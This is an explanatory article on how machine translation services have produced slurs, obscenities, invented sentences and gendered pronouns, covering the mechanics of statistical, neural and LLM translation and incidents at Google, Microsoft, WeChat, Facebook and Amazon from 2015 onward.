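# Offensive, Invented and Biased Output from Machine Translation Services

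## How translation systems produce text, and the ways content can be added

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Most people use it through a free online service, where they paste in a text (the source) and get back a version in another language (the target, or translation). Google Translate, the most widely used of these services, started in 2006. At its tenth anniversary it was handling more than 100 billion words a day, according to a Google figure quoted in Teach You Backwards' *Into the Black Box of Google Translate*, a web-book sharply critical of the service.

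A machine translation usually conveys only what the source contains, whether well or badly. Occasionally it adds something, such as a swear word, a threat, a sentence on another subject, or a "she" where the source didn't specify the person's sex. How this happens depends on how the system produces text, and the method has changed twice since 2006.

### Three generations of systems

Commercial systems before 2006 were mostly rule-based, with vocabularies and grammars that linguists wrote by hand. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) announced Google's alternative, statistical machine translation. Och's team fed a computer billions of words, including both plain text in the target language and human translations aligned with their originals, and applied statistical learning to them. The aligned text yields a table of words and phrases, with counts of how often each one matched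 each counterpart. The plain target-language text yields a model of which word sequences are usual in that language. To translate, the system cuts the source into short phrases, looks up candidates in the table and picks the combination that scores best overall. It handles the phrases largely independently, which makes the sentences choppy. But each stretch of output comes from an entry in the table, so anyone investigating an odd word can check the entry behind it.

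In September 2016 Google began to replace this with neural machine translation, in which one network takes in the whole sentence and produces the translation. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, reported at least 55% to 85% fewer errors on several major language pairs, as judged by bilingual raters on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Google first used the system for Chinese to English, which accounted for about 18 million translations a day. Le and Schuster acknowledged that the system could still make mistakes no human translator would make, such as dropping words. The rest of the industry also moved to neural systems, and Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, listed Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Yandex among the companies running them.

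The third generation is the large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text-generating network that can translate when asked. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) announced that the service's text translation would now use Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, beginning in the United States and India with English and nearly 20 other languages. In *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, the Japanese blogger 石井 (2026) found in September 2026 that the Android app in Japan let users switch between an "advanced" Gemini model and the older "classic" one, but saw no sign yet of the switch on the web or on iPhones. Two people who enter the same sentence into Google Translate in the same week may therefore be using different kinds of system, which could help explain why only one of them gets an insulting translation.

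### Where the training text comes from

Statistical and neural systems both learn from parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences paired with their translations. Professional translation is expensive, so the builders of these collections mostly gather text that was translated for another reason. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, lists the usual official sources as European Parliament proceedings, European Union law and United Nations documents. Scripture and film subtitles are also common sources. For a German–English experiment, Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, used five ready-made collections from a public repository. Subtitles made up most of the data, with 13.9 million sentences, compared with 1.1 million from medical text, 715,000 from law, 480,000 from translations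 of the Koran and 338,000 from software projects.

Translated text is plentiful for only a few languages. English and German share millions of sentence pairs, while a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, may have a few thousand or fewer. Builders therefore use programs that crawl multilingual websites and match sentences automatically. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) used a typical procedure in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. Software splits the text into sentences and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the sentence in the other language with the closest numbers and, if the distance is below a chosen threshold, treats the two as a translation pair. Further filters remove pairs with, for instance, suspicious lengths. Nobody reads millions of pairs one by one, and manual audits of web-crawled text have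 found systematic faults.

### From source to translation

A neural system starts by splitting rarer words into pieces, because its fixed vocabulary (50,000 entries in Koehn and Knowles' system) can't hold every word in a language. The splits follow frequent letter sequences and may not match the grammar. In Koehn and Knowles' data, the system split the surname "Elabdellaoui" into E, lab, d, ell, a and oui, and reproduced it correctly. It split the German verb "einkesselte", used for police closing in on someone, into ein, kes, sel and te. The verb had not occurred in the training text, and the system wrote that police "stabbed" him. A statistical system left the word in German, so readers could see that something was missing, but nothing in the neural system's fluent English sentence shows that the stabbing was invented.

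Next, the encoder, one half of the network, turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list based on the other pieces, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan".

The other half, the decoder, then writes the translation piece by piece. At every step it computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. Two things feed into that computation: the encoded source, weighted towards the parts most relevant at that step (the mechanism is called attention), and the pieces already written. The system selects a piece, feeds it back in and computes the next step, until the selected piece is a special marker for the end of the sentence. Stap gives the standard formula:

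$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the source, y is a translation of m pieces, y_t is the piece at position t, and y_<t is everything written before it. The large symbol means "multiply these together". Suppose the source is German "Guten Morgen". Given that source, and using made-up numbers, the decoder assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Good", 0.9 to "morning" after "Good", and 0.95 to the end marker after "Good morning". The whole translation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so most systems use beam search, which keeps only the best partial translations at each step, typically four to ten.

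The formula means that each new piece depends on both the source and what the system has already written. It does not require a piece to correspond to anything in the source. The decoder has also learned which words tend to follow which in the target language, so if the source is garbled or unlike anything in training, it can continue a sentence from that knowledge alone. Translated text with little or no relation to the source is called hallucination. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) look for hallucination by measuring source contribution, which is how far each output word depended on the source rather than on the words before it. They treat a low value as a warning sign.

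Training adjusts the network to minimize −log p(y | x), summed over every pair of source sentence x and translation y in the corpus. This makes the translations in the corpus as probable as possible. Training does not check whether they are correct, so any text paired with a source sentence counts as the right answer, even if it is a stray caption or an insult.

Koehn and Knowles showed how differently the two older generations of systems fail. They translated a line from the subtitle collection, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), using systems each trained on only one kind of text.

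| Training text | Statistical output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |
| Software | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Medicine | Schaue by dich around. | the reference number and title of an agency's work programme |
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |

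The test is deliberately harsh, and systems trained on all five collections together translated the line correctly. The neural output is also not always fluent, as the last row shows. Still, the statistical systems mostly left German words untranslated, which made their failures easy to see, while several of the neural systems produced presentable text unrelated to the source.

Most LLMs handle the instruction, the source and the translation as one continuous sequence, without a separate encoder, and predict each piece from everything before it. They also learn from general text rather than from a parallel corpus. Briakou and colleagues studied PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and traced part of its ability to translate to translations that were in its training text by accident. About 1.4% of the training passages mixed English with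 another language, and 0.34% held at least one sentence together with its translation. These passages contained more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages. When the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version without such pairs, translation into English from well-resourced languages fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point score of overlap with human translations. The loss was smaller at eight billion parameters, so accidental parallel text is probably not the whole explanation for the largest models.

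An LLM can also do things with a sentence other than translate it. When the prompt gave PaLM no worked examples and labelled the languages in English ("French:"), PaLM responded in the right language for only 69% of sentences to be translated from English. Writing the label in the language itself ("Français:") raised that to 97%. Developers can narrow the behaviour further with extra training on parallel text, and Stap notes that as few as 32 examples make a difference.

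### Four failures

Complaints about translation services mix up several faults. The four examples that follow are invented.

The French sentence "La batte dormait dans la grange" is a mistranslation of the English "The bat slept in the barn". "Batte" means a bat for hitting a ball; the animal is a "chauve-souris". Every word of the translation corresponds to a word in the source, but one has the wrong sense.

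A system translates a shop sign reading "Closed on Mondays" into German as "Die Kommission hat den Bericht angenommen" ("The Commission has adopted the report"). The system has invented this sentence, since no part of it comes from the sign. The wording suggests that the network learned from European Union documents.

Researchers use the term "added toxicity" when a translation contains profane, hateful, sexual or abusive wording and its source has none. For example, a system might translate "My neighbour is tall" as "Mon voisin est un grand idiot", where "grand" corresponds to "tall" but nothing in the source corresponds to "idiot".

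The Finnish sentence "Hän on sairaanhoitaja" becomes "She is a nurse". The pronoun "hän" doesn't specify gender, so the translation adds it. This is the most forgivable of the four kinds of addition, because English singular pronouns usually mark gender. A human translator would check the rest of the text for the person's gender, or write "they". A system that translates one sentence at a time has only the probabilities it learned in training, and most writing about nurses uses "she".

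The categories overlap in one place, because "added toxicity" describes what the reader gets, while "mistranslation" and "hallucination" describe how it came about. An insult can arise either way, and Costa-jussà and colleagues give a real example of each. In a mistranslation, the word "gangly" in an English sentence about a "gangly child" became a Catalan word meaning "bastard". In a hallucination, the French translation of "I love being chubby" had a fair equivalent for "chubby", followed by a vulgar noun that matched nothing in the English. The distinction matters in practice because they recommend cleaning up the training data to reduce mistranslations and treat reducing hallucination as a separate job.

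An offensive translation is not an error if the source is offensive. Someone who receives a threatening message in a language they cannot read needs to know about the threat, and so does a court. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) write in *ReSeTOX* that when the purpose is to represent the source faithfully, deleting toxicity is an error just as adding it is. They hold that additions do more damage to users' trust. That may well be true of everyday use, but for the person under threat, deletion is the worse mistake. Costa-jussà and colleagues count only additions, so their figures don't measure how often systems tone a text down.

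Nobody can therefore identify added content from the translation alone. "Mon voisin est un grand idiot" is a correct translation if the English sentence insulted the neighbour, but adds an insult if it did not. A reader who doesn't know the source language can at most be suspicious. The sleeping "batte" or a Commission report on a shop door might prompt a second look, but the insult reads as the writer's own opinion, and "She is a nurse" gives no cause for doubt.

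Readers also trust translations more than they need to. Teach You Backwards compares translation with image search, where people scroll past pictures that don't suit them because they can see what each one shows. They accept the translation they are given because they have no way to judge it. The book is a polemic, but it also reports its own tests, in which speakers of many languages rated Google's translations from English. A Polish evaluator living in the United States accepted word-for-word Polish versions of English idioms as fine translations, since she knew the idioms and could fill in the meaning. An evaluator in Warsaw, who had only the Polish to go on, had no idea what the original phrases were.

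## Obscenities and insults from single wrong words, 2015 to 2020

Most of the translation errors that newspapers reported between 2015 and 2020 involved a single wrong word or name. These errors are easier to study than invented sentences, because anyone who reads both languages can compare the wrong word with the source word it replaced. But the companies rarely explained what caused the errors, so the likely explanations come mostly from journalists' tests and linguists' inferences.

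### Google Translate and the word "gay"

On 24 January 2015 Andre Banks, executive director of the LGBT campaign group All Out, noticed that Google Translate offered slurs for the word "gay". PinkNews' *Google apologises for translating ‘gay’* (2015) linked the slurs to a new feature that listed several translations of a word. Translating "gay" into French, Spanish or Portuguese produced offensive results, and the English suggestions for the Russian "гей" included "fairy", "sodomite", "pansy boy" and "homosexualist". All Out's petition drew more than 50,000 signatures in under 24 hours, according to The Advocate (2015). Business Insider's *Google Apologizes After Its Translator Produced Homophobic Slurs For The Word 'Gay'* dated the fix to two days after Banks's discovery, but GCN's *Google Apologises for 'Gay' Translations* (2015) described the changes as still under way.

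Google apologised in a statement to All Out. In the passage GCN quoted, it said its systems produce translations "automatically based on existing translations on the web". That fits the statistical systems of the time, which kept tables of how often words were matched in existing translations. Somewhere on the web, people had translated a neutral word with a slur or a slur with a neutral word, and every such pair added to a count. A slur with a modest count would normally stay hidden because the system shows only its best choice, but a list of alternatives also shows lower-ranked entries. The new feature may therefore have exposed pairings that had been in the tables for some time, though Google never said so.

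Unlike a printed dictionary, the list also did not label offensive words. Banks objected that people use the service to learn languages, and that "the common words aren't the same as the terrible words". A learner who saw "gay" and "sodomite" in one list had no reason to think they differed in tone.

### "Mordor"

A year later Google Translate produced political insults. It translated "Російська Федерація", Ukrainian for "Russian Federation", into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. It turned the surname of Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, into "sad little horse". Ukrainian media reported the results on 4 January 2016, and screenshots spread on social networks in Ukraine and Russia. RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'* reports that "Mordor" was the translation on 5 January, but the outlet's own test that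 day did not reproduce a third reported result, "occupiers" for "Russians". Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien’s land of evil* (2016) notes that Google corrected "Mordor" the same day.

Google called it an ordinary mistake by a system that looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents. Such mistakes do happen with names. In October 2008, users found that Microsoft's English–German system translated the name of one party's candidate in the American election as the name of someone from the other party. *Politically Incorrect Machines* (2008), by Vikram Dendi of Microsoft's translation team, explained that the software that matches sentences with their translations sometimes matches the wrong ones. For a common word, the many correct matches outweigh the few bad ones, but a person's name may occur only a few times in millions of sentences,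 so one bad match can determine its translation.

That could conceivably explain Lavrov, but it doesn't explain "Russian Federation" well, because the phrase must be among the most common in any collection of Ukrainian and Russian official text. Gizmodo's *Google Fixed a Bug Where “Russia” Automatically Translated to “Mordor”* suggested that the system had picked up metaphors from the web. To learn this one, the system would need many Ukrainian texts with "Russian Federation" whose Russian versions had "Mordor" in the same place. Ukrainians' use of the nickname among themselves would not be enough.

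Many people suspected a prank by users, since Google let anyone suggest a better translation. In Gulf News' *Don't use Google Translate to annoy trolls*, the columnist Leonid Bershidsky called a mere glitch "highly unlikely". He argued that a small dedicated group could change the translation of a name because any one name is rare in bilingual text. He thought the same had happened when the Korean for "Supreme Leader", Kim Jong-un's title, came out as "Mr Squidward", a cartoon character. His argument has the same weakness as the bad-match theory, because "Russian Federation" isn't rare. A prank could change its translation only if Google gave users' suggestions more weight than ordinary documents.

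In August 2016, Microsoft's Bing translator turned "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, into "Saudi Arabia", apparently because of translations supplied by users. Saudis called for a boycott. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in the country, apologised and pointed to the user translations. The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* reported that an alternative could take the top place once more than 1,000 people had suggested it, and that this caused the error. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, drawing on the same interview, reported Najjar as saying only that this could have been the cause.

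In The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error that referred to politician*, Google said that the service "works without the intervention of human translators", which does not rule out tampering by many users through the suggestion button. Tampering best explains why several insults on one theme appeared at once, but nobody published proof of it, and RFE/RL listed earlier errors with the opposite political slant. In November 2015 "All-Ukrainian" had become "All-Russian", and in mid-2015 the Ukrainian name "Revolution of Dignity" had been translated into Russian as "political crisis in Ukraine". Either pranksters on both sides were tampering with the service, or the system could produce slanted output without them.

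### A slur that depended on the rest of the sentence

On 11 October 2017 Ann James, a black American theatre director in Shanghai, told her Chinese colleagues on the messaging app WeChat that she was running late. She read their replies through the app's translation function, which rendered one of them as calling her the N-word. eChinacities printed the original, "黑老外还是迟到", roughly "the black foreigner is still late". James doubted that her colleague would use the word, and another friend confirmed that "黑老外" (hei laowai, "black foreigner") was neutral.

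She posted about it, and the local magazine That's tried the phrase in different sentences. It reported in *WeChat in Racism Storm, Translates 'Black Foreigner' into N-Word* (2017) that the app sometimes gave "foreigner" or "black foreigner" and sometimes the slur, particularly when the sentence contained a negative adjective. Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating ‘Black Foreigner’ as N-Word* reported similar results from that evening and gave "late" and "lazy" as examples of words that triggered the slur. WeChat apologised, said it had fixed the problem as soon as users reported it, and confirmed that the app used neural machine translation.

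In a neural system a distant word can have this effect, because the encoder adjusts its representation of each piece of the source according to the rest of the sentence. If the training text included abusive posts that paired the phrase with complaints about lateness or laziness, and the English side used the slur, the network would become more likely to produce the slur when the phrase and a complaint appeared together. The Chinese expression may also have contributed, since eChinacities notes that it can come across as a slur in a negative context. In an older statistical system, which translated phrase by phrase, "late" would have been less likely to change the word used for a person.

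The magazine's tests allow a different explanation. The app mostly credited Microsoft Translator when the result was neutral, and named no provider when the slur appeared. Microsoft's own sites gave neutral versions of the same phrases. WeChat was evidently using at least two systems, and the wording of a message may have determined which one translated it. If so, one system may have produced the slur whatever the adjective was, with the adjective affecting only the choice of system. WeChat did not explain how it chose between systems or where the slur came from.

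### "Good morning"

Four days after James's message, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, holding a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption was a one-word morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest to Magid (2017), whose article *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* adds that the bulldozer had increased the officers' suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him after several hours.

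Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language group, apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo, quoted in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. He said that the system had "misinterpreted what this individual posted" but did not explain why.

Readers of a linguistics blog did better, in the comments under Language Log's *“Good morning” considered dangerous* (2017). The caption was يصبحهم, literally "may He make them spend the morning", a short form of a colloquial wish that God give people a good morning. They proposed three ways to get from there to violence:

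- Exchange one letter and the word becomes يذبحهم, "he will slaughter them". This was the favourite explanation at first. But the output was the milder "hurt", and a system that had read "slaughter" should have written "slaughter".
- Leave out one letter and the word becomes يصبهم, which can mean "hurt" in, for instance, medical contexts. One of the readers who had discussed the first theory found this much more convincing.
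- Change nothing. Large Arabic dictionaries give the verb a further sense, "to attack by morning". No speaker uses it in conversation, and the reader who found it compared the choice to taking "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelling.

The greeting belongs to spoken Arabic, and most parallel text is formal. When another reader entered the word in Google Translate, it returned "Become them", which is also wrong and suggests that the word was unfamiliar to more than one system. Facebook's neural system was also new. The company had announced that August, in *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, that it had moved all of its 4.5 billion daily translations to neural networks. The AI Incident Database reproduces a remark by Ayan from the same period about how much informal language Facebook users write. The most plausible explanation is that the system treated an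 unfamiliar dialect word as a similar, better-known one. This is an inference, and the rare dictionary sense could produce the same output.

"Hurt" in English and "attack" in Hebrew may reflect the same error. One commenter pointed out that the Hebrew verb in the translation can mean to strike, harm or even insult, but shares its letters with the everyday noun for a terrorist attack. An officer already looking at a bulldozer would probably have read it as a reference to a terrorist attack.

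### Xi Jinping's name in Burmese

In January 2020 Xi Jinping made the first visit to Myanmar by a Chinese leader in almost two decades. Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, posted about it in Burmese on her official Facebook page. On 18 January, the second day of the visit, Facebook's English translation included "Mr Shithole, President of China arrives at 4 PM", according to an AFP report published by Frontier Myanmar. The obscenity recurred throughout the translation. A headline from the Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, also became "Dinner honors president shithole".

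Journalists were the first to notice the error. Poppy McPherson, who ran the Reuters bureau in Myanmar, posted screenshots on Twitter and credited another user with finding it. Google Translate did not make the same error. Global Voices reported that Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct its error and switched off Burmese-to-English translation in the meantime, although Reuters said it was unclear how long the error had lasted.

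Facebook at first said that it was "working to identify the cause". It then said that its Burmese data did not contain Xi's name, and that the system replaced words missing from the data with words that had similar syllables. To test this explanation, the company translated other Burmese words that began with "xi" or "shi", which Burmese writes with the same character, and these also produced "shithole".

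The test makes a prank unlikely, because someone who had planted an insult for Xi would have had no reason to change the translations of unrelated words that begin with the same sound.

Facebook did not describe how the guessing worked. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2019), published three months earlier, describes in detail the Burmese–English system with which the company's researchers had won an international competition. There is no evidence that the site used this system, but it illustrates how a network that works with pieces of words can turn an unknown name into an obscenity.

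The organisers supplied about 222,600 pairs of Burmese and English sentences from news articles, textbooks and other texts. That is roughly a sixtieth of the German–English subtitles in Koehn and Knowles' experiment. Chen and colleagues' software used this text to build a vocabulary of 10,000 pieces shared by both languages. It used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Frequent words end up as one piece, while names that are rare or absent in the text are split into several.

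Burmese has no capital letters, and writers put few spaces between words, so nothing in the post about Xi marks the three syllables of his name as a name. The software splits them into whatever pieces are in its vocabulary and represents each piece with numbers the network learned from other words containing it. If a piece occurred mostly in the word for excrement, its numbers will reflect that meaning.

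The decoder then has to output something, and because its probabilities always add up to one, some piece ranks highest even when the evidence for every candidate is weak. In an example with made-up numbers, the pieces available for the correct answer are "X", "i", "Jin" and "ping". The training data never paired these Burmese pieces with "X", so the network gives "X" a probability of 0.03. The pieces after it are more likely, at 0.9 for "i", 0.5 for "Jin" and 0.95 for "ping". For the obscenity, the network gives "shit" a probability of 0.12 and then "hole" 0.8, because "hole" often follows "shit" in the English training text.

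$$0.03 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.013 \qquad\qquad 0.12 \times 0.8 = 0.096$$

The system gives the obscenity less than one chance in ten, but chooses it because it is seven times as likely as the next candidate. Readers see only the chosen word, in fluent English, and not its low probability. The system receives the same pieces each time the name occurs, so it is likely to make the same choice again, which would explain why one post contained the word so many times.

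Burmese speakers could hear the resemblance. In an interview with The New York Times, a Mr. Wong compared the name with "chi kyin phyin", roughly "feces hole buttocks". The linguist Julian Wheatley, who was in Rangoon at the time, compared the sounds for Language Log's *President Shithole*. In his transcription, the first syllables differ mainly in the opening consonant, "sh" against "ch", the second only in tone, and the third by a "y" sound. He still called the explanation "a bit far-fetched", since the three obscene syllables do not form a normal Burmese compound. Facebook's test is another reason for caution, because if other words with the same first syllable also became "shithole", that syllable alone may have caused the error, and the likeness of the other two may be a coincidence.

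The live system may instead have guessed without splitting the name into pieces, by looking up a similarly spelled word. In 2017 Facebook's neural network wrote a placeholder when it had no translation for a word, used attention to find the source word behind it, and looked that word up in a bilingual word list drawn from the training data. An exact lookup would fail on a name missing from the list, but one that accepted the nearest spelling would return a word with similar syllables, as Facebook said.

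Each version of the problem was worse in Burmese. Computers store Burmese letters in two incompatible ways, Unicode and Zawgyi, so the same word can appear as two different strings of characters. Chen and colleagues had to detect and convert the Zawgyi text before training. Because parallel text was scarce, they also used an English-to-Burmese system to translate 18 million English news sentences, which greatly improved their scores. English news mentions Xi constantly, but a system trained without his name in Burmese would produce an unreliable spelling, which would then enter the training data. More English news would therefore not necessarily have closed this gap.

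Human translators spell out unknown foreign names by sound, and software could do the same long before 2020. Hermjakob, Knight and Daumé (2008), in *Name translation in statistical machine translation*, trained an Arabic–English system to recognise when to spell a name out and when to translate it. It rendered names more accurately than three of four professional translators. They had 7 million sentence pairs to train on, about thirty times as many as the competition offered for Burmese.

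Facebook already had evidence that its Burmese translations were poor. In 2018 it temporarily removed the function after Reuters showed that it had translated a post calling for the killing of Muslims as "I shouldn’t have a rainbow in Myanmar". The Irish Times' *Facebook* recalled this example in its report on Xi. The earlier error attracted far less ridicule than the Xi error but was arguably more dangerous, because it hid a call to murder from anyone who checked the post in English.

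### Amazon's Swedish shop

Amazon opened its Swedish site on 28 October 2020, and shoppers began posting its product descriptions the same day. Listings for several rapeseed products used "våldtäkt", the Swedish word for the crime of rape, instead of "raps", the word for the plant. DW's *Amazon's Sweden launch snagged by language errors* (2020), citing the newspaper Aftonbladet, also mentions a greeting card with a large rooster that the site described with a crude reference to male genitals. Another listing described a silicone baking mould as suitable for "chocolate, feces, goose water, and bread", in the English version given by the American Translators Association.

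The association attributed many of the errors to machine translation of English words with several meanings, including "rape", "trunks" and "cock". Such errors are among the oldest in the field and are usually harmless. In 2008 a user of Microsoft's translator entered the words for a metal paint can and got the Spanish for "a metal paint is able to", because the system took "can" for the verb. Microsoft (2008) published the example on its blog. The same mistake produces an obscenity when the wrong sense is obscene. Product titles are especially prone to wrong-sense errors because they are short and rarely contain a verb or a second sentence that would settle the meaning.

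Some Swedes doubted this and suspected a publicity stunt. In MultiLingual's *Was Amazon’s Giant Translation Gaffe a Marketing Ploy?*, a Swedish localisation consultant named Lind said that the mistakes "don’t resonate with machine translation". She said that even Google Translate would have avoided them, and that Amazon would surely have filtered out vulgar words. The comparison with Google proves little, since Google's system had also handled Xi's name correctly on the day that Facebook's failed. Lind said the site had even translated trade names, which professionals mark to be left unchanged, and this suggests that nobody was checking the translations. She also noted that Amazon's rules made sellers responsible for translating their descriptions, so the faults may have come from many sellers using different tools. The site's country menu also showed the Argentine flag for Sweden.

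### Sorting the cases by cause

The Xi case is the only one in which the provider named a specific cause and supported it with a test. The table separates confirmed facts from inferences. It includes Bing's "Saudi Arabia" case because it is the closest thing to an admission that users could change a translation.

| Likely cause | Case | What the provider confirmed | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
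| Frequent pairings in the data | Google, "gay" | The system learns from existing translations on the web | The list of alternatives exposed lower-ranked slurs |
| Wrong sense of an ambiguous word | Amazon Sweden | No cause | A machine translated the listings and took the wrong sense |
| Wrong sense, or confusion with a similar word | Facebook, "good morning" | The system misinterpreted the post | All three routes from the greeting to "hurt" |
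| Context that shifts the choice | WeChat | The app used neural translation | Negative words brought out the slur, directly or by sending the message to another system |
| Unknown name | Facebook, Xi Jinping | The name was missing, and the system guessed from similar syllables | How the guess worked, whether by word pieces or by a lookup |
| Possible tampering by users | Google, "Mordor" | Nothing beyond an automatic error | Users planted the insults |
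| Possible tampering by users | Bing, "Saudi Arabia" | An executive pointed to user suggestions, by one account only as a possibility | Whether the suggestions were coordinated |

The best evidence in these cases came from changing one thing in the source and translating it again, as That's did with adjectives and Facebook with syllables. Outsiders can run this test only until the fault is fixed. For "Mordor", someone could have entered other names of countries and ministers, or the same names in a full sentence, to see how far the insults went, but Google had corrected the translation by the day after the first reports.

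## Invented sentences from neural systems, 2016 to 2021

In July 2018, less than two years after Google began its move to neural translation, users discovered that Google Translate turned repeated syllables into religious prophecy. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, typed "dog" 19 times, chose Maori as the source language and got an English passage that opened with "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the end times and the return of Jesus. Nothing in the input corresponded to any of this, whereas "Mordor" and the obscenity for Xi Jinping had each replaced a real name in the source.

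Other users and journalists found more examples. Strings of "ag" produced sentences about "the sons of Gershon", a clan in the Old Testament. Motherboard gives the source language as Somali, but *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) gives it as Irish. According to *Google Translate shows bizarre messages about the end of the world* (Cuthbertson, 2018), 13 repetitions of "goo", entered as Somali, came back as an order to cut off a penis and chop it into pieces. Non-repetitive input could also produce invented sentences. An English question broken up by stray spaces and entered as Somali became "It is a great way to make it so much better".

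Justin Burr, a Google spokesperson, told Motherboard that the output was "a function of inputting nonsense into the system, to which nonsense is generated". Some Reddit users suspected that the sentences came from other people's emails or private messages. Burr denied this and said the service learns from translations on the web and has no access to private messages. He would not say whether the training text included scripture. The example Motherboard sent to Google stopped producing invented sentences, but all those Cuthbertson tried a few days later still did.

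Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, blamed the switch to neural networks. Such a network learns to produce text that looks like human language whatever the input, he told Motherboard, so very unfamiliar input is likely to yield a fluent but unrelated sentence. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, added that little translated text exists in Somali, Hawaiian and Maori. If Google had filled the gap with the Bible, which exists in many languages, the network might return a piece of it, he said.

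Scripture can't be the only source, however. The Doomsday Clock passage probably derives from a religious web page from 2015 or 2016, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had its clock set at three minutes to midnight. The biblical sentences weren't exact copies either. One that Kelleher quotes says there were 150,000 sons of Gershon, whereas the book of Numbers counts 7,500.

Motherboard also considered sabotage, either by Google employees or by users of the "Suggest an edit" button. Rush thought that Google's quality filters would probably catch this, but they did let many edits through. Teach You Backwards' *Conclusions* describes a four-year test in dozens of languages in which Google adopted at most 40% of the suggested edits. Navlakha (2018), in *Google Translate is fucking up and sending out doomsday messages*, got the prophecy with only 16 repetitions of "dog" and reported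 that it grew longer and darker with each addition. To produce such results, saboteurs would have had to plant text for many lengths of string in several languages, or hope that the network would extend a few planted examples to all the others.

### Later reports from Instagram and TikTok

Similar outputs have appeared since, though the evidence is mostly screenshots, recordings and users' reports. *Translategate* (Alex, 2025) traces the rumours about Instagram to early 2023. Commenters found that variations of "ooga booga" brought up the app's translate button, and that the translations could be racist, sexual or just rambling. In December of that year, *If You Type "Ooga Booga" in an Instagram Comment* (Corbett, 2023) reported that the translation mentioned a woman's private parts.

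By October 2025 the comments from early 2023 no longer showed the fault, but Alex found that some comments under a December 2023 post did. Google Translate also still gave strange English for "ooga booga" entered as Somali, and for a Bulgarian example. The radio station B93 describes the same game on TikTok, where some users entered "riririri" and got "Suffering" four times in a row. That output may be partly a translation, since "riri" is a Maori word for anger, according to the station's page.

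A Reddit user cited by Alex blamed user contributions for the whole series. Alex pointed out that the planted text would have had to keep working from 2018 to 2025, and looked for an explanation in the systems' design. Users would also have had to tamper with each company's service separately. A weakness common to neural systems fits the reports better, but without statements from the companies this remains a guess.

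### How a translation loses its source

A little arithmetic makes Rush's explanation more exact. With x again standing for the source, Bayes' rule splits the decoder's probability for the next piece into two factors:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times \frac{p(x \mid y_{<t}, y_t)}{p(x \mid y_{<t})}$$

The first factor is the probability of the piece given only the translation so far. The fraction is how much more likely the source becomes if this piece comes next. The network doesn't calculate these factors separately, but separating them shows what happens when the source carries no information.

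Suppose a network has learned from a corpus full of scripture and has just written "the sons of". The numbers are made up.

| Next word | Judged by "the sons of" alone | Source is about the sons of farmers | Source is "ag ag ag ag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershon | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Israel | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| farmers | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| All other words | 0.199 | 0.084 | 0.199 |

The sentence about farmers multiplies the probability of "farmers" by 900 and divides the probability of "Gershon" by 50. The string of syllables fits every continuation equally badly, so the fraction is always 1 and the last column is the same as the column for "the sons of" alone. Given the syllables, the network is therefore continuing a text rather than translating one.

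This favours passages that the network has memorised. An ordinary sentence might open with a common word with a probability of 0.2, but it can continue in many ways, so each of the next nine words has a probability of perhaps 0.5. A memorised verse might open with a rarer word, at 0.05, but each word after that is nearly certain, at 0.9.

$$0.2 \times 0.5^{9} \approx 0.0004 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.019$$

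The verse ends up about fifty times as probable as the ordinary sentence, even though its opening word is less probable. Beam search will find the verse as long as that word stays among the few partial translations the system keeps.

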